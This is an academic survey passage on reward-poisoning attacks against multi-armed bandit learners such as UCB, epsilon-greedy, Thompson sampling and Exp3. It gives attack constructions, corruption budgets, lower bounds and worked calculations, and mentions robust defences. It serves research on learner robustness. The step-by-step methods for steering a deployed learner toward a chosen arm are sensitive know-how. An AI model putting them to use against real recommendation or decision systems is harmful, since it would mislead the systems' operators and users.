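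Hosseini and colleagues argue that this attack requires less of an attacker than the earlier online attacks, in which the attacker must be inside the server while the learner runs. But their attacker must still have the exact log that the evaluator will use and get the evaluator to download the altered weights. The log would be available if the evaluator used a public benchmark with published outputs. To distribute the weights, the attacker could publish a modified copy of a popular reward model, though an evaluator could detect the change by comparing the copy's checksum, or its scores on a few stored images, with the original's.

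## Poisoning by an attacker who sees each choice

An attacker who edits a stored log can often get the target arm pulled next with a small change, but the unaltered rewards that follow soon reverse the effect. An attacker who sees each pull can respond to those rewards as they arrive. The basic method is to lower the reward whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, and leave it unchanged otherwise. The learner's estimates for the other arms fall below its estimate for the target, so it seldom pulls them and the attacker seldom has to intervene. This can keep the learner on the target for nearly all T rounds, with a total change to the rewards of order log T or less.

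Unless stated otherwise, costs in this section are l1 costs, and the attacker may change a reward by any amount.

### The oracle attack

The simplest version, which Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack, assumes an attacker who knows every arm's true mean. Let gₐ be arm a's mean minus the target arm's mean, and let ε be a small positive margin. Each time the learner pulls a non-target arm a, the attacker subtracts gₐ + ε from the reward, or leaves the reward unchanged if gₐ + ε is negative.

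The learner now faces an ordinary stochastic bandit. Each arm's rewards still come from a fixed distribution, but the target has the highest mean, by at least ε. A learner whose regret is of order log T on every stochastic bandit will therefore pull the other arms only on the order of log T times. The attacker changes the reward by a bounded amount on each of those pulls, so the total change to the rewards is also of order log T.

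Promotion is inefficient here, although some of the offline attacks relied mostly on it. An attacker who raises the target's rewards has to do so at almost every pull of the target, and a successful attack produces nearly T of those pulls, so the total change to the rewards is linear in T. A single false reward at the start would also have to be of order T to have a lasting effect, because later unaltered rewards dilute it (own observation).

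An attacker who doesn't know the means could subtract the same constant A from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues prove that this succeeds exactly when A is larger than the largest gₐ. In their simulations with a gap of 1, A = 1.2 kept the learner on the target almost all the time. With A = 0.8, the better arm still looks better by 0.2, so the learner keeps pulling it even though the attacker subtracts 0.8 from its reward each time.

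### Attacking epsilon-greedy without knowing the means

Jun and colleagues' main attacks estimate the means while the learner runs. They use the quantity

β(n) = σ·√((2/n)·log(π²Kn²/(3δ)))

which is chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's honest empirical mean stays within β(n) of its true mean for every number of pulls n. Here δ is the attacker's tolerance for failure.

When an epsilon-greedy learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that arm's empirical mean down to 2β below the target's, with β evaluated at the target's number of pulls. The attacker never alters the target's rewards, but the target's empirical mean can still drift as more of them arrive. At worst, it is β above its true mean now and later falls to β below it, a drop of 2β. The non-target arm's empirical mean therefore stays below the target's until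 the learner pulls that arm again, and the learner chooses the target whenever it isn't exploring.

The learner still explores at random, and the attacker cannot prevent that. Each exploratory pull of a rival brings in an honest reward that is about gₐ too high, and the attacker has to cancel it. If the exploration probability falls like 1/t, there are order log T such pulls, and the cost is of order

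(Σₐ gₐ)·log T + σK·√(log T)

up to log log factors. The attacker needs to know σ but not the exploration schedule. In simulations with two arms and εₜ = 1/t, the cost grew in proportion to log t, and faster for larger gaps. The learner pulled the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

### Attacking UCB

UCB needs a larger margin, because a rival with few pulls has a large exploration bonus. Jun and colleagues add a constant Δ₀, which can be called the push. After every attacked pull, the rival's empirical mean is at least 2β + Δ₀ below the target's. The target soon has so many pulls that its own bonus and the 2β margin are negligible. UCB then returns to a rival with n pulls only if the rival's bonus is at least as large as the push:

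3σ·√(log t/n) ≥ Δ₀, or n ≤ 9σ²·log t/Δ₀²

The theorem's bound is two pulls higher than this for each rival. The number of pulls doesn't depend on the true gap, since the learner sees only the gap that the attacker has created. The true gap affects how much the attacker must change the reward on each pull, which is roughly gₐ + Δ₀. If Δ₀ is fixed at about σ, the total change is again of order log T.

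Jun and colleagues ran this attack for 10 million rounds, and in the run they plot, UCB pulled the better arm only twice. They report that the attacker changes the rewards by a large amount near the beginning, after which the total change grows slowly. The 2β margin contributes to this pattern because it is widest when the target has few pulls. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.62 after the target's first pull (own calculation).

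### Where root log T comes from

Take two arms with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and T = 100,000, and leave out noise and the 2β margin. Let the target's true mean be 0 and the rival's 1. The formula above gives the number of rival pulls for any push, and each pull costs 1 plus the push (own calculations):

| Push below the target | Rival pulls | Change per pull | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 104 | 1.1 | 114 |
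| 0.2 | 26 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| 1.02 | 1 | 2.02 | 2.02 |

Doubling the push adds only about 0.1 to the corruption needed per pull at the top of the table, but it removes three quarters of the pulls. The number of pulls cannot fall below one, because the learner has to try each arm once.

The same trade-off in symbols gives the order of the cost. To hold a rival at n pulls until round T, the attacker needs a push of 3σ·√(log T/n), so the total is

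n·(g + 3σ·√(log T/n)) = n·g + 3σ·√(n·log T)

Both terms increase with n, so the attacker should aim for n = 1, which requires changing the rewards by a total of g + 3σ·√(log T). The second term is UCB's bonus at the end of the run for an arm pulled once, and the attacker must outweigh it. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, gives essentially this argument. If the horizon were 10 billion rounds instead of 100,000, log T would double. The attack with a push of 0.1 would then have to change the rewards by a total of 228, and the attack with one large change would have to change them by 2.44 (own calculation).

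The smaller total requires one large change. With a push of 0.1, the rival's recorded rewards average −0.1, one standard deviation below the target's mean, so the rival would look only slightly worse than the target in the log. With a push of 1.02, the rival's only record is −1.02, ten standard deviations below the target's mean and twenty below the rival's own. As T grows, this record has to become more extreme, in proportion to √(log T). A system that rejects impossible rewards would block the change. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) raises this objection and also questions whether a real attacker can intervene in every round. *Beyond Reward Suppression* proves for UCB that the total can grow as a power of T when the attacker is limited to valid false records.

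The attacker must also be present from the start to keep the total corruption small. If the learner has already pulled the rival n = 10,000 times with honest rewards, the formula gives a total corruption of about 10,100, nearly all of which cancels those earlier rewards. An attacker who kept using small pushes of 0.1 would do worse still, since the learner would need about 100,000 more poisoned pulls before the rival's mean fell to the target's (own calculation). The totals of about 2 or 114 therefore apply only to attacks on a new learner.

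### When the attacker does not know the horizon

The push of 1.02 is right for T = 100,000, but if the learner runs longer, the rival's bonus eventually exceeds it. Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows T can reduce the total change to the rewards to order √(log T), but they left open whether this is possible without knowing T.

Zuo showed that it is. The fuller version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, which appeared in the AISTATS proceedings in 2024, uses a push that grows exponentially with the rival's number of pulls. After the nth pull, the rival's mean is at least 3σ·eⁿ below the target's, plus the usual 2β. Leaving out the 2β, UCB pulls the rival again only when √(log t/n) exceeds eⁿ. With one pull, this happens after about 1,600 rounds. With two, it takes about 10⁴⁷ rounds (own calculation).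 Zuo proves in general that UCB pulls each rival at most about ½·log log T times, and that the total cost is of order

Kσ·√(log T) + Σₐ gₐ

up to log log factors, where gₐ counts as zero for arms worse than the target.

Zuo compared this attack with Jun and colleagues' in simulations with two arms and a million rounds. No trial had more than two pulls of the rival under the new attack. The costs were:

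| Gap | σ | Jun and colleagues, on UCB | Zuo, on UCB | Zuo, on Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

The simple formulas account for the UCB figures. For a gap of 1 and σ = 0.1, a push of σ gives 124 pulls, each needing a reward change of 1.1. The total is 137, close to the 129.4 in the table. A single pull under Zuo's attack needs a change of 2.4, made up of 1 for the gap, 0.82 for the push and, if δ is 0.05, 0.62 for the 2β margin (own calculations). The comparison favours Zuo's attack somewhat, because Jun and colleagues' attack also needs a much smaller total change when the push is larger.

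The attack on Thompson sampling also lowers the rival's mean until a random draw from its distribution almost never exceeds the target's. Zuo's learner draws with variance 1/n regardless of the true noise, so the √(log T) term in the total corruption required is not multiplied by σ. As a result, attacking Thompson sampling takes more corruption than attacking UCB when σ is 0.1 and less when σ is 2.

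### Lower bounds

Zuo also proves that no attack on UCB can do much better. Consider the last round in which the learner pulls the target. If the attack has worked, this round is late and the target has nearly all the pulls, so its bonus is close to zero. The rival's index must nevertheless be lower than the target's. The attacker must therefore have cancelled both the gap and the rival's bonus, which requires a total change of at least about

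n·g + 0.22σ·√(n·log T)

for a rival with n pulls. Since n is at least 1, the cost is at least of order √(log T). The argument counts changes to the target's rewards as well, so promotion doesn't offer a way around it.

For large enough T, an attacker whose changes to the rewards total less than g + 0.22σ·√(log T) − 1 fails with probability 0.9, meaning that the learner pulls the better arm more than T/26 times. This bound shows how the required total must grow with T but is a poor guide to its actual size. With a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and T = 100,000, the threshold is only 0.07, whereas the attack with one large change needs a total of about 2 (own calculation). Thompson sampling has a similar bound of g + 0.1·√(log T).

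Epsilon-greedy has a higher lower bound, of order g·log T, so Jun and colleagues' attack on it already had the best possible order. Lowering the rival's empirical mean far enough delays its next pull under UCB, but this doesn't help against epsilon-greedy, because exploration rounds ignore the empirical means. The learner keeps pulling the rival at random, and each pull yields an uncorrupted reward that the attacker has to cancel.

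However, an attack on epsilon-greedy can succeed with little total change to the rewards. With two arms and εₜ = 1/t, the learner tries the rival arm only about six times in 100,000 rounds, so with a gap of 1 the attacker changes the rewards by about 6 in total. This is three times the total for the best attack on UCB, but far below the 114 for a small push (own calculation).

### Any good learner is vulnerable

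These attacks are tailored to particular rules, but the proof of the oracle attack uses only the learner's regret bound, so it applies whether the learner ranks arms by medians, a Bayesian posterior or a neural network. A learner whose regret is of order log T on every stochastic bandit must learn to avoid arms with lower recorded rewards, and it cannot distinguish an arm that is really worse from one whose rewards an attacker has lowered.

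Liu and Shroff set out to give an attack that is equally general but doesn't require the attacker to know the means. They call it ACE, for adaptive attack by constant estimation. The attacker sees every reward before changing it and so can keep a record of the honest empirical means. When the learner pulls a non-target arm a, the attacker subtracts

x̄ₐ − x̄* + β(Nₐ) + β(N*)

or nothing if this is negative, where the means are the honest ones and the star marks the target. With high probability, this amount is at least gₐ. The attacker has to know σ, but not which algorithm the learner uses. Liu and Shroff's theorem states that for any learner whose regret is of order log T with high probability, the attack secures T − o(T) pulls of the target at a cost of order log T. They present it as the first result to show that no good stochastic bandit algorithm can withstand an online attack.

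The proof has a gap because it reuses the argument for constant attacks, in which the altered rewards come from fixed distributions. Under ACE, the amount subtracted changes as the estimates improve, so the learner's guarantee for fixed distributions does not directly apply. The margin by which the rival appears worse also shrinks towards zero as the rival is pulled more often.

This affects UCB with the 3σ bonus (own derivation). When n is large, β(n) is close to 2σ·√(log n/n), and the average of this margin over the rival's first n pulls is about twice as large, 4σ·√(log n/n). UCB stops returning to the rival only when the average margin matches the bonus 3σ·√(log T/n), which happens when n is about T^(9/16). The number of rival pulls, and therefore the total change the attacker makes to rewards, grows as a power of T. In an idealised run with two arms, a large gap, δ = 0.05 and no noise,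 the learner pulls the rival about 30 times in 10,000 rounds, 130 times in 100,000 and 550 times in a million (own calculation). If growth were logarithmic, the number of pulls would rise by only a fifth between 100,000 and a million rounds.

In Liu and Shroff's simulations over 100,000 rounds, ACE changed rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attacks did against epsilon-greedy, and by much more against UCB. Liu and Shroff attribute this to the attacker not knowing which algorithm the learner uses, but the shrinking margin probably contributes. ACE still succeeds against UCB, since T^(9/16) is a vanishing share of T. Subtracting a fixed extra amount each time would bring the total change back to order log T for UCB (own derivation).

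The general conclusion holds without ACE, because an attacker rarely needs precise estimates. If all honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so the attacker can subtract 1.1 from every non-target reward. If the system accepts recorded rewards below zero, Jun and colleagues' result for constant attacks then guarantees success against any learner with logarithmic regret, with a total change to the rewards of order log T (own observation). The attacker doesn't need to know the means, the noise level or the algorithm.

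So against an observing attacker, the learner is vulnerable because of its low regret, not because it uses the empirical mean. A learner with low regret quickly gives up on arms that look bad, and the attacker needs to intervene only when the learner tries one. Zuo cites a general result by He and colleagues from 2022. If a learner has regret R(T) without an attack, some observing attacker with a budget of order R(T) can make its regret linear, so a smaller budget is enough against a learner with lower regret.

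The choice rule still affects exactly how much the attacker must change the rewards in total. Because UCB adds a bonus of known size, the attacker can replace a hundred small changes with one large one. Replacing the mean with a median would not stop that attack, since the mean and median of a single reward are the same. A median would help against an attacker who arrives later and tries to cancel thousands of unaltered rewards with one enormous change (own observation).

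*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows the same for contextual bandits with a simple construction. Each visitor has a number x between −1 and 1. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives either x for every visitor or −x for every visitor, with equal probability. There is no noise, so a single unaltered reward would normally reveal which case holds. The attacker changes the second arm's reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls it. Both arms then look identical, so no learner can do better than guess. An attacker with budget C can continue for at least C rounds, and the learner loses an average of a quarter of a unit in each (own calculation). Every learner's regret on this class of problems must therefore include a term proportional to C.

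A learner can avoid capture if it keeps trying every arm in a fixed share of rounds, roughly as Zuo's smoothed-response defence does, but its regret is then linear even without an attack. Wang and colleagues instead study learners designed for an attacker who sees each choice but has a limited total budget.

### Adversarial bandits

In an adversarial bandit, the rewards need not come from fixed distributions. Someone may choose them in advance, in any pattern, to make learning difficult. Papers usually state these problems in terms of losses between 0 and 1 and measure regret against the single arm with the lowest total loss in hindsight. The standard algorithm, Exp3, has regret of order √T. It chooses arms at random, with probabilities based on estimated total losses, and divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm, so it does not rank arms by their empirical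 means.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, show that even learners built for hostile losses can be poisoned. Their attacks work against any algorithm whose regret is of order T^α, where α is at least ½ and below 1, and keep every altered loss between 0 and 1.

In the easier case, the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum of 1. The attacker leaves the target's losses alone and raises every other arm's loss to 1. The learner sees only the loss of the arm it pulls, so it behaves as it would in an environment without an attacker that had those losses. Its regret guarantee covers that environment even if the target's losses vary over time, so this proof avoids the difficulty with ACE. Each pull of another arm adds at least ρ to the regret, so the learner can make only order T^α/ρ such pulls, and the attacker changes the loss by at most 1 on each.

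If the target's loss is sometimes 1, the attacker must also lower it slightly, because losses cannot exceed 1 and the other arms therefore cannot be made to look worse. Ma and Zhou cap the target's loss in round t at 1 − t^(−(1−α)/2), which for Exp3 is 1 − t^(−1/4). The reduction shrinks over time, but slowly enough for the learner to detect the difference between the target and the other arms. The total size of the changes is of order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3. If the target's loss is always 1, the attacker alters almost every round, so the number of altered rounds grows linearly with T although the total size of the changes does not (own observation).

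Ma and Zhou prove that any attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm must change the feedback by a total of at least order T^α against some learner with this regret rate. Their attack for the easier case therefore has the best possible order. For the general case, a gap remains between this lower bound and the T^((1+α)/2) that their attack uses.

In Ma and Zhou's simulations of a million rounds, the target arm had a constant loss of 0.5 and the other arm a constant loss of 0. Exp3 pulled the target in 1.5% of rounds without the attack and in 98.5% with it, and the attack cost was about 14,500. When the target's loss was always 1, Exp3 pulled it in 92.4% of rounds under the general attack, with an attack cost of 114,000. Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a robust version of Exp3 that takes an assumed attack budget as an input. In the easier problem, where the target's loss was 0.5,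 ExpRb pulled the target in 98.3% of rounds with an assumed budget of √T. Raising the assumed budget to T^0.9 reduced the share to 63.2% and increased the attack cost to 368,000, but it also makes ExpRb's regret guarantee much weaker.

These attacks require thousands of times more total change to the rewards than those on UCB, though the problems differ. The orders of growth differ because Exp3 explores more than UCB, so it keeps returning to the arms that the attacker has to make look bad. Ma and Zhou note that their attack becomes more effective and requires less change to the rewards as the learner's regret rate improves.

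They also point out that low regret doesn't necessarily protect against this attacker. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 1 − 1/√T. A learner that pulls the worse arm in every round has a regret of only √T, which is within Exp3's guarantee. An attacker can therefore get the worse arm pulled in every round without raising regret above its normal order.

### Budgets for an observing attacker

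The table gives orders of growth in T, omitting log log factors. All the attacks on stochastic bandits can change rewards by any amount, while Ma and Zhou's attacks keep losses between 0 and 1.

| Learner | Attack | l1 cost | Count cost | What the attacker must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any with regret of order log T | Oracle or constant attack (Jun and colleagues) | log T | log T | The gaps, or an upper bound on them |
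| Any with regret of order log T | ACE (Liu and Shroff) | log T as stated; about T^(9/16) on UCB (own derivation) | Same as l1 | σ |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε falling like 1/t | Jun and colleagues | log T | log T | The rule and σ |
| UCB | Jun and colleagues, fixed push | log T | log T | The rule and σ |
| UCB | Jun and colleagues, push set for the horizon | √(log T) | Constant | The rule, σ and T |
| UCB | Zuo | √(log T) | log log T | The rule and σ |
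| Thompson sampling, normal rewards | Zuo | √(log T) | log log T | The rule and σ |
| Adversarial, regret of order T^α, target's loss bounded below 1 | Ma and Zhou | T^α | T^α | The range of losses |
| Adversarial, regret of order T^α, any losses | Ma and Zhou | T^((1+α)/2) | Up to T | The range of losses and α |

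## Poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the choices

If a learner chooses at random and the attacker cannot see its choices, copying the earlier attacks would require corrupting every round. The attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2021 corrupts only the first rounds. It works because the learner evaluates each arm by the average reward it has recorded for that arm, so the empirical mean is a cause of the weakness in this setting.

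### The three phases

Rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker knows the learner's rule, the horizon and, in the basic version, the target's true mean μ.

1. For the first C₁ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0.
2. For the next C₂ rounds, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and every other arm's reward to 0.
3. For the rest of the run, the attacker does nothing.

In the first phase, the attacker makes every arm pay 0, including the target, so that the learner keeps dividing its pulls among them and each rival quickly builds up a long record of zeros. If the attacker lowered only the rivals' rewards, the learner would soon avoid the rivals and record few false zeros for them. The second phase puts the target ahead, and by the third, the learner pulls the rivals too rarely for honest rewards to correct their averages.

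Promotion alone is much weaker. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026) study a manipulator who sees a UCB learner's records, gives a chosen arm high rewards at first and then stops. They give a formula for how many rounds the learner then stays with that arm. But with two arms and UCB1's usual bonus, the learner returns to a rival with a single recorded reward by round 7, whatever rewards between 0 and 1 the manipulator arranges (own calculation). A long effect therefore requires a smaller exploration bonus or rivals with longer records. The first phase of Xu and colleagues' attack produces these longer records.

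### A run with 100 corrupted rounds

In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, the better arm has a mean of 0.9, the target has a mean of 0.8 and T is 50,000. Against UCB, the first phase lasts 34 rounds and the second 66, so the attacker corrupts 0.2% of the rounds. After that, UCB almost never pulls the better arm. The rest of this subsection explains why, using my own calculations and assuming that each reward is 0 or 1.

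Their version of UCB has the index

empirical mean + √(log T/n)

where n is the arm's number of pulls. In the first phase both means are 0, so the arm with fewer pulls has the higher index. The learner alternates and records 17 zeros for each arm. The better arm's index is then √(10.82/17), or about 0.798. It stays there until the learner pulls the arm again, because the formula uses the fixed horizon T.

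In the second phase, the learner records 66 ones for the target, which bring its mean to 0.795 and its index to 1.16. Honest rewards then keep the mean close to 0.8. The target's bonus shrinks, but it is still 0.015 in the last round, about eight times the standard deviation of the mean. The target's index therefore stays above 0.8, slightly higher than the better arm's 0.798, and the learner doesn't try the better arm again. The attack raises the number of times UCB pulls the target from about 820 to 49,983, and the expected loss from about 80 to about 5,000.

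The margin is small, because after only 16 zeros the better arm's index would be 0.822 and UCB would return to it around round 21,700. The unpoisoned reward from that pull would be 1 with probability 0.9, which would raise the index to 0.857, and UCB would usually stay with the better arm from then on.

By the same calculation, if the attacker set only the better arm's rewards to 0, UCB would not record the seventeenth zero until about round 21,700. The first phase sets both arms' rewards to 0, which reduces this to 34 rounds. The second phase could be cut to ten rounds, because the target's exploration bonus makes up for its low mean while unaltered rewards raise that mean.

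### What the exploration bonus leaves out

UCB adds a bonus to each arm's empirical mean to allow for noise, so with unpoisoned rewards an arm's index should rarely fall below its true mean. Under the attack, the better arm's index is 0.798, below its true mean of 0.9. Unpoisoned rewards would produce 17 zeros in a row with probability 10⁻¹⁷ (own calculation), but UCB uses only the mean and count of an arm's rewards, so it treats this record like any other with the same mean and count.

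Corruption introduces a bias that this bonus does not cover. If the attacker changes an arm's recorded rewards by a total of at most C, the empirical mean can be off by up to C/n on top of the noise. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, add this amount to the usual margin of error. With C = 100 and n = 17, the extra term is 5.9 (own calculation), so the learner would keep trying the better arm. Ordinary UCB omits the term, in effect assuming that C is 0.

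More data would dilute the bias from the 100 corrupted rounds. If the learner saw every arm's reward in every round, the better arm's average would overtake the target's after about round 760 (own calculation). But UCB sees only the rewards of the arms it pulls, so it must pull an arm to collect more data on it.

According to *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026), an adversary can bias the empirical means of UCB-type rules enough to cause linear regret once total corruption exceeds order log T. This threshold fits attacks that keep rewards between 0 and 1. Zuo's attacker, who sees the learner's choices, needs only order √(log T), but must be able to record rewards far outside that range.

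### Three conditions and a theorem

Xu and colleagues' class of mean-based algorithms, introduced earlier, rests on three conditions. With everything else unchanged:

1. The choice probabilities depend only on the arms' empirical means and numbers of pulls.
2. A higher empirical mean never lowers an arm's chance of selection.
3. More pulls never raise that chance for an arm that trails in empirical mean.

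The first condition still lets a rule use the round number, since the pull counts add up to the number of rounds so far.

Xu and colleagues prove that for any mean-based algorithm with sublinear regret on clean data, there is some bandit problem on which an attacker can cause expected regret proportional to T by corrupting o(T) rounds. This theorem doesn't establish that the attack works on every problem, or that the attacker can choose any target. They prove stronger results of that kind separately for UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling.

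The term "mean-based" has another meaning in the economics of learning. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) introduced it for algorithms that rarely choose an option whose average is clearly below the best. In *Mean-based algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) give a version for an unknown horizon, in which the learner chooses an arm with probability at most γₜ if that arm's average trails another's by more than γₜ, and γₜ shrinks to zero. These averages include the rewards of arms the learner did not pull. Exp3 can be mean-based in this sense but not in Xu and colleagues' sense, and Xu and colleagues' attack does not defeat it.

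### The proof by three bandit problems

The proof uses three problems with the same two arms, A and B. The attacker wants the learner to pull B.

| Problem | A's honest reward | B's honest reward | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mean 1 | Mean ½ | All three phases |
| 2 | Always 0 | Always 1 | First phase only |
| 3 | Always ⅛ | Always ¼ | None |

The proof shows that if the learner has sublinear regret on problems 2 and 3, it must have linear regret on problem 1. If its regret on problem 2 is not sublinear, the learner is already vulnerable there, since the attacker corrupts only o(T) rounds of that problem.

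In problem 3, B is the better arm, so the learner can pull A only a sublinear number of times. Let k be such that, with probability at least ½, A gets at most k pulls by the time B has had T/2. The attacker makes the first phase of problem 1 last 14k rounds. Both arms give reward 0 in those rounds, and one of them must get at least half of the pulls with probability at least ½. That arm is labeled A, so A receives at least 7k zeros with that probability.

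In the second phase of problem 1, A gives a reward of 0 and B gives a reward of 1. These are the same rewards the learner would receive in problem 2 after the zeros there had stopped. Because the learner has sublinear regret on problem 2, it soon chooses mostly B, so B gives as many ones as the attacker needs within a sublinear number of rounds.

The attacker then stops. After 7k zeros, k more pulls of A raise its mean to at most k/8k = ⅛, even if each gives a reward of 1. With high probability, B's mean stays above ¼. Compared with problem 3, until A has had those k pulls, its mean is no higher, it has more pulls behind it, and B looks at least as good. By the second and third conditions, the learner is therefore no more likely to choose A than in problem 3. With constant probability, B gets T/2 pulls before A gets k more, even though A's expected reward is twice B's. The expected regret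 is therefore at least T/16.

One step of the published proof needs a small repair. It compares the two runs when B has been pulled equally often since the attack ended. But in problem 1, B was also pulled in the first two phases, and the conditions do not cover how the leading arm's pull count affects the choice. Under UCB, a higher count shrinks the leader's bonus and makes the other arm more likely to be chosen. Comparing the runs when B's total pulls are equal fixes this (own derivation).

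The proof also shows that the attack requires less corruption when the learner has low regret, as is the case when the attacker can see the choices. If R is the learner's regret on problem 3, k can be at most about 16R, so the first phase lasts at most about 224R rounds (own calculation). The constant is far too large to be useful as an estimate.

### The cost for each learner

**UCB.** A rival's index after n zeros is √(log T/n), which falls to μ when n reaches log T/μ². Each of the K arms needs that many zeros, so

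C₁ = K·log T/μ²

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, corrupting order K·log T/μ² rounds makes UCB pull the target in all but order K·log T/μ² rounds. Their proof sets C₂ to C₁·μ/(1 − μ), which would be about 136 rounds in the experiment. Returning the target's mean to μ takes only 1/K of that, or 68 rounds, close to the 66 they used (own calculation). By the formula, the attack needs many more corrupted rounds when the target's mean is close to 0, the lowest permitted reward.

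An epsilon-greedy learner with a constant exploration rate ε keeps trying every rival throughout the run. Each exploratory pull adds an uncorrupted reward, so the attacker must record enough zeros at the start to offset them all. The attack therefore requires corruption of order Tε/μ + K, up to logarithmic factors.

Xu and colleagues print the usual choice of ε as order T^(2/3), which cannot be right because ε is a probability. It should be order T^(−1/3), up to factors for the number of arms and a logarithm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves a regret bound for this choice. Tε is then order T^(2/3), which matches the corruption level Xu and colleagues state.

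For T = 50,000, an exploration rate of T^(−1/3) is about 0.027, so the learner explores in about 1,360 rounds and tries the better arm in half of them. The attacker needs about 85 zeros in that arm's record to keep its mean below 0.8. Xu and colleagues used 150 rounds for each of the first two phases, which gives about 75 zeros if the learner breaks ties at random. At this exploration rate, the better arm would regain the lead around round 44,000, ignoring noise. Their plots show the target staying ahead to the end, so they probably used a lower rate or a tie-breaking rule that favoured the better arm in the first phase (own calculations).

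The tie-breaking rule matters because the first phase leaves every mean at exactly 0. The proof assumes the learner then chooses all arms equally often. If it always picks the first arm on its list and the target is first, the rivals get hardly any zero rewards. An attacker who knows this could give a rival a tiny positive reward in the first phase to draw pulls to it (own observation).

A learner whose exploration rate falls as 1/t is much easier to attack. It would try the better arm only about four times between round 20 and round 50,000, so ten rounds in each of the first two phases should be enough in this example (own calculation).

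**Thompson sampling.** Xu and colleagues analyse the version for clicks, in which each arm starts with a uniform distribution over its click rate. For a fixed number of arms K, the attack corrupts order log T/μ² rounds. The bound grows exponentially with K because the proof multiplies the probabilities of beating each rival as if these events were independent. This growth is probably an artefact of the proof, since all arms have similar records at the start of the second phase and the target should win about one draw in K (own observation).

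The experiment again used 34 and 66 rounds. After 17 zeros, the chance that a draw for the better arm exceeds 0.8 is 0.2¹⁸, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Nine zeros would keep the chance of any such draw in 50,000 rounds below 1% (own calculations).

Further simulations, each repeated 100 times, used a better arm with a mean of 1 and targets with means of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Non-target pulls grew in proportion to log T for UCB and Thompson sampling, and to T^(2/3) for epsilon-greedy, as the theorems predict.

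The attacker doesn't need to know μ in advance. It can set all rewards to 0 while estimating μ from the honest rewards, and end the first phase once the estimate is precise enough. Xu and colleagues prove that the amount of corruption needed stays of the same order. They count one observation for each pull of the target, but an attacker who cannot see the choices cannot count those pulls. However, in their protocol the attacker sees every arm's honest reward in every round, so it can estimate μ faster. With μ estimated this way, the attack in the UCB example would take about 240 corrupted rounds instead of 100 (own calculation).

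### Which variants meet the conditions

UCB1, MOSS and KL-UCB satisfy all three conditions, so the theorem covers them. UCB-V and UCB-Tuned use the sample variance and generally fail the first condition. When rewards are 0 or 1, the mean determines the variance, so the theorem covers UCB-Tuned, but UCB-V can still fail the second condition. For example, in round 1,001, UCB-V gives a higher index to an arm with four clicks in five showings than to one with five clicks in five, because the second arm's sample variance is zero (own calculation). UCB2 fails the third condition because in the middle of an epoch it is certain to pull the same arm next, even if that arm is trailing.

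Thompson sampling with click rewards also fails the third condition, although Xu and colleagues include it in the class. The uniform prior pulls click-rate estimates towards one half, most strongly when an arm has few showings, so more showings at the same click rate can make an arm more likely to be chosen. Suppose one arm has a single click from a single showing, and another has a click rate of 90%. The second arm has the lower empirical mean, but Thompson sampling chooses it with probability 71% after it has had 10 showings and 75% after 20 (own calculation). The condition does hold with normal rewards, an uninformative prior and two arms. The failure doesn't affect Xu and colleagues' separate theorem for Thompson sampling, which doesn't rely on the definition of the class.

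A rule can fail a condition and still be vulnerable to the attack. The table shows how many zeros bring the better arm's index below 0.8 in the experiment's setting, with K = 2 and T = 50,000 (own calculations).

| Rule | Index after n zeros | Zeros per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCB, as in the experiment | √(log T/n) | 17 |
| UCB1 | √(2·log T/n) | 34 |
| UCB with the 3σ bonus, σ = 0.5 | 1.5·√(log T/n) | 39 |
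| MOSS | √(log(T/(K·n))/n) | 12 |
| KL-UCB, c = 0 | 1 − T^(−1/n) | 7 |
| UCB-Tuned | √(log T/(4n)) | 5 |

For MOSS, the attacker should add a thirteenth zero, because the target's bonus disappears after 25,000 pulls and noise could then push its index below 0.798. The attacker needs the fewest zeros against the rules with the tightest bonuses. KL-UCB and UCB-Tuned soon stop choosing an arm that has only returned 0, which is sensible when the recorded rewards have not been altered.

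Explore-then-commit doesn't meet the first condition as stated, because it ignores the means after the test phase. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but a direct attack is easy. With a fixed design of n pulls per arm, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and all others to 0 during the K·n test rounds. The target then has a mean of 1 and the others have 0, so the learner commits to the target for the rest of the run. If the learner has sublinear regret, K·n must be o(T), so the attacker corrupts only o(T) rounds. The target's true mean doesn't matter, because the learner never switches arms after committing (own derivation).

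The attacker rarely needs to corrupt the whole test phase. If the learner pulls the arms in a known order, the attacker can predict every choice and alter only the rewards that matter, with almost as little corruption as in the offline attack. If the order is random, the attacker can corrupt both arms' rewards in some of the rounds. With true means of 0.6 and 0.4 and 200 pulls per arm, corrupting about 67 rounds closes the gap between the arms' averages in expectation, and corrupting about 115 leaves a margin for noise (own calculations).

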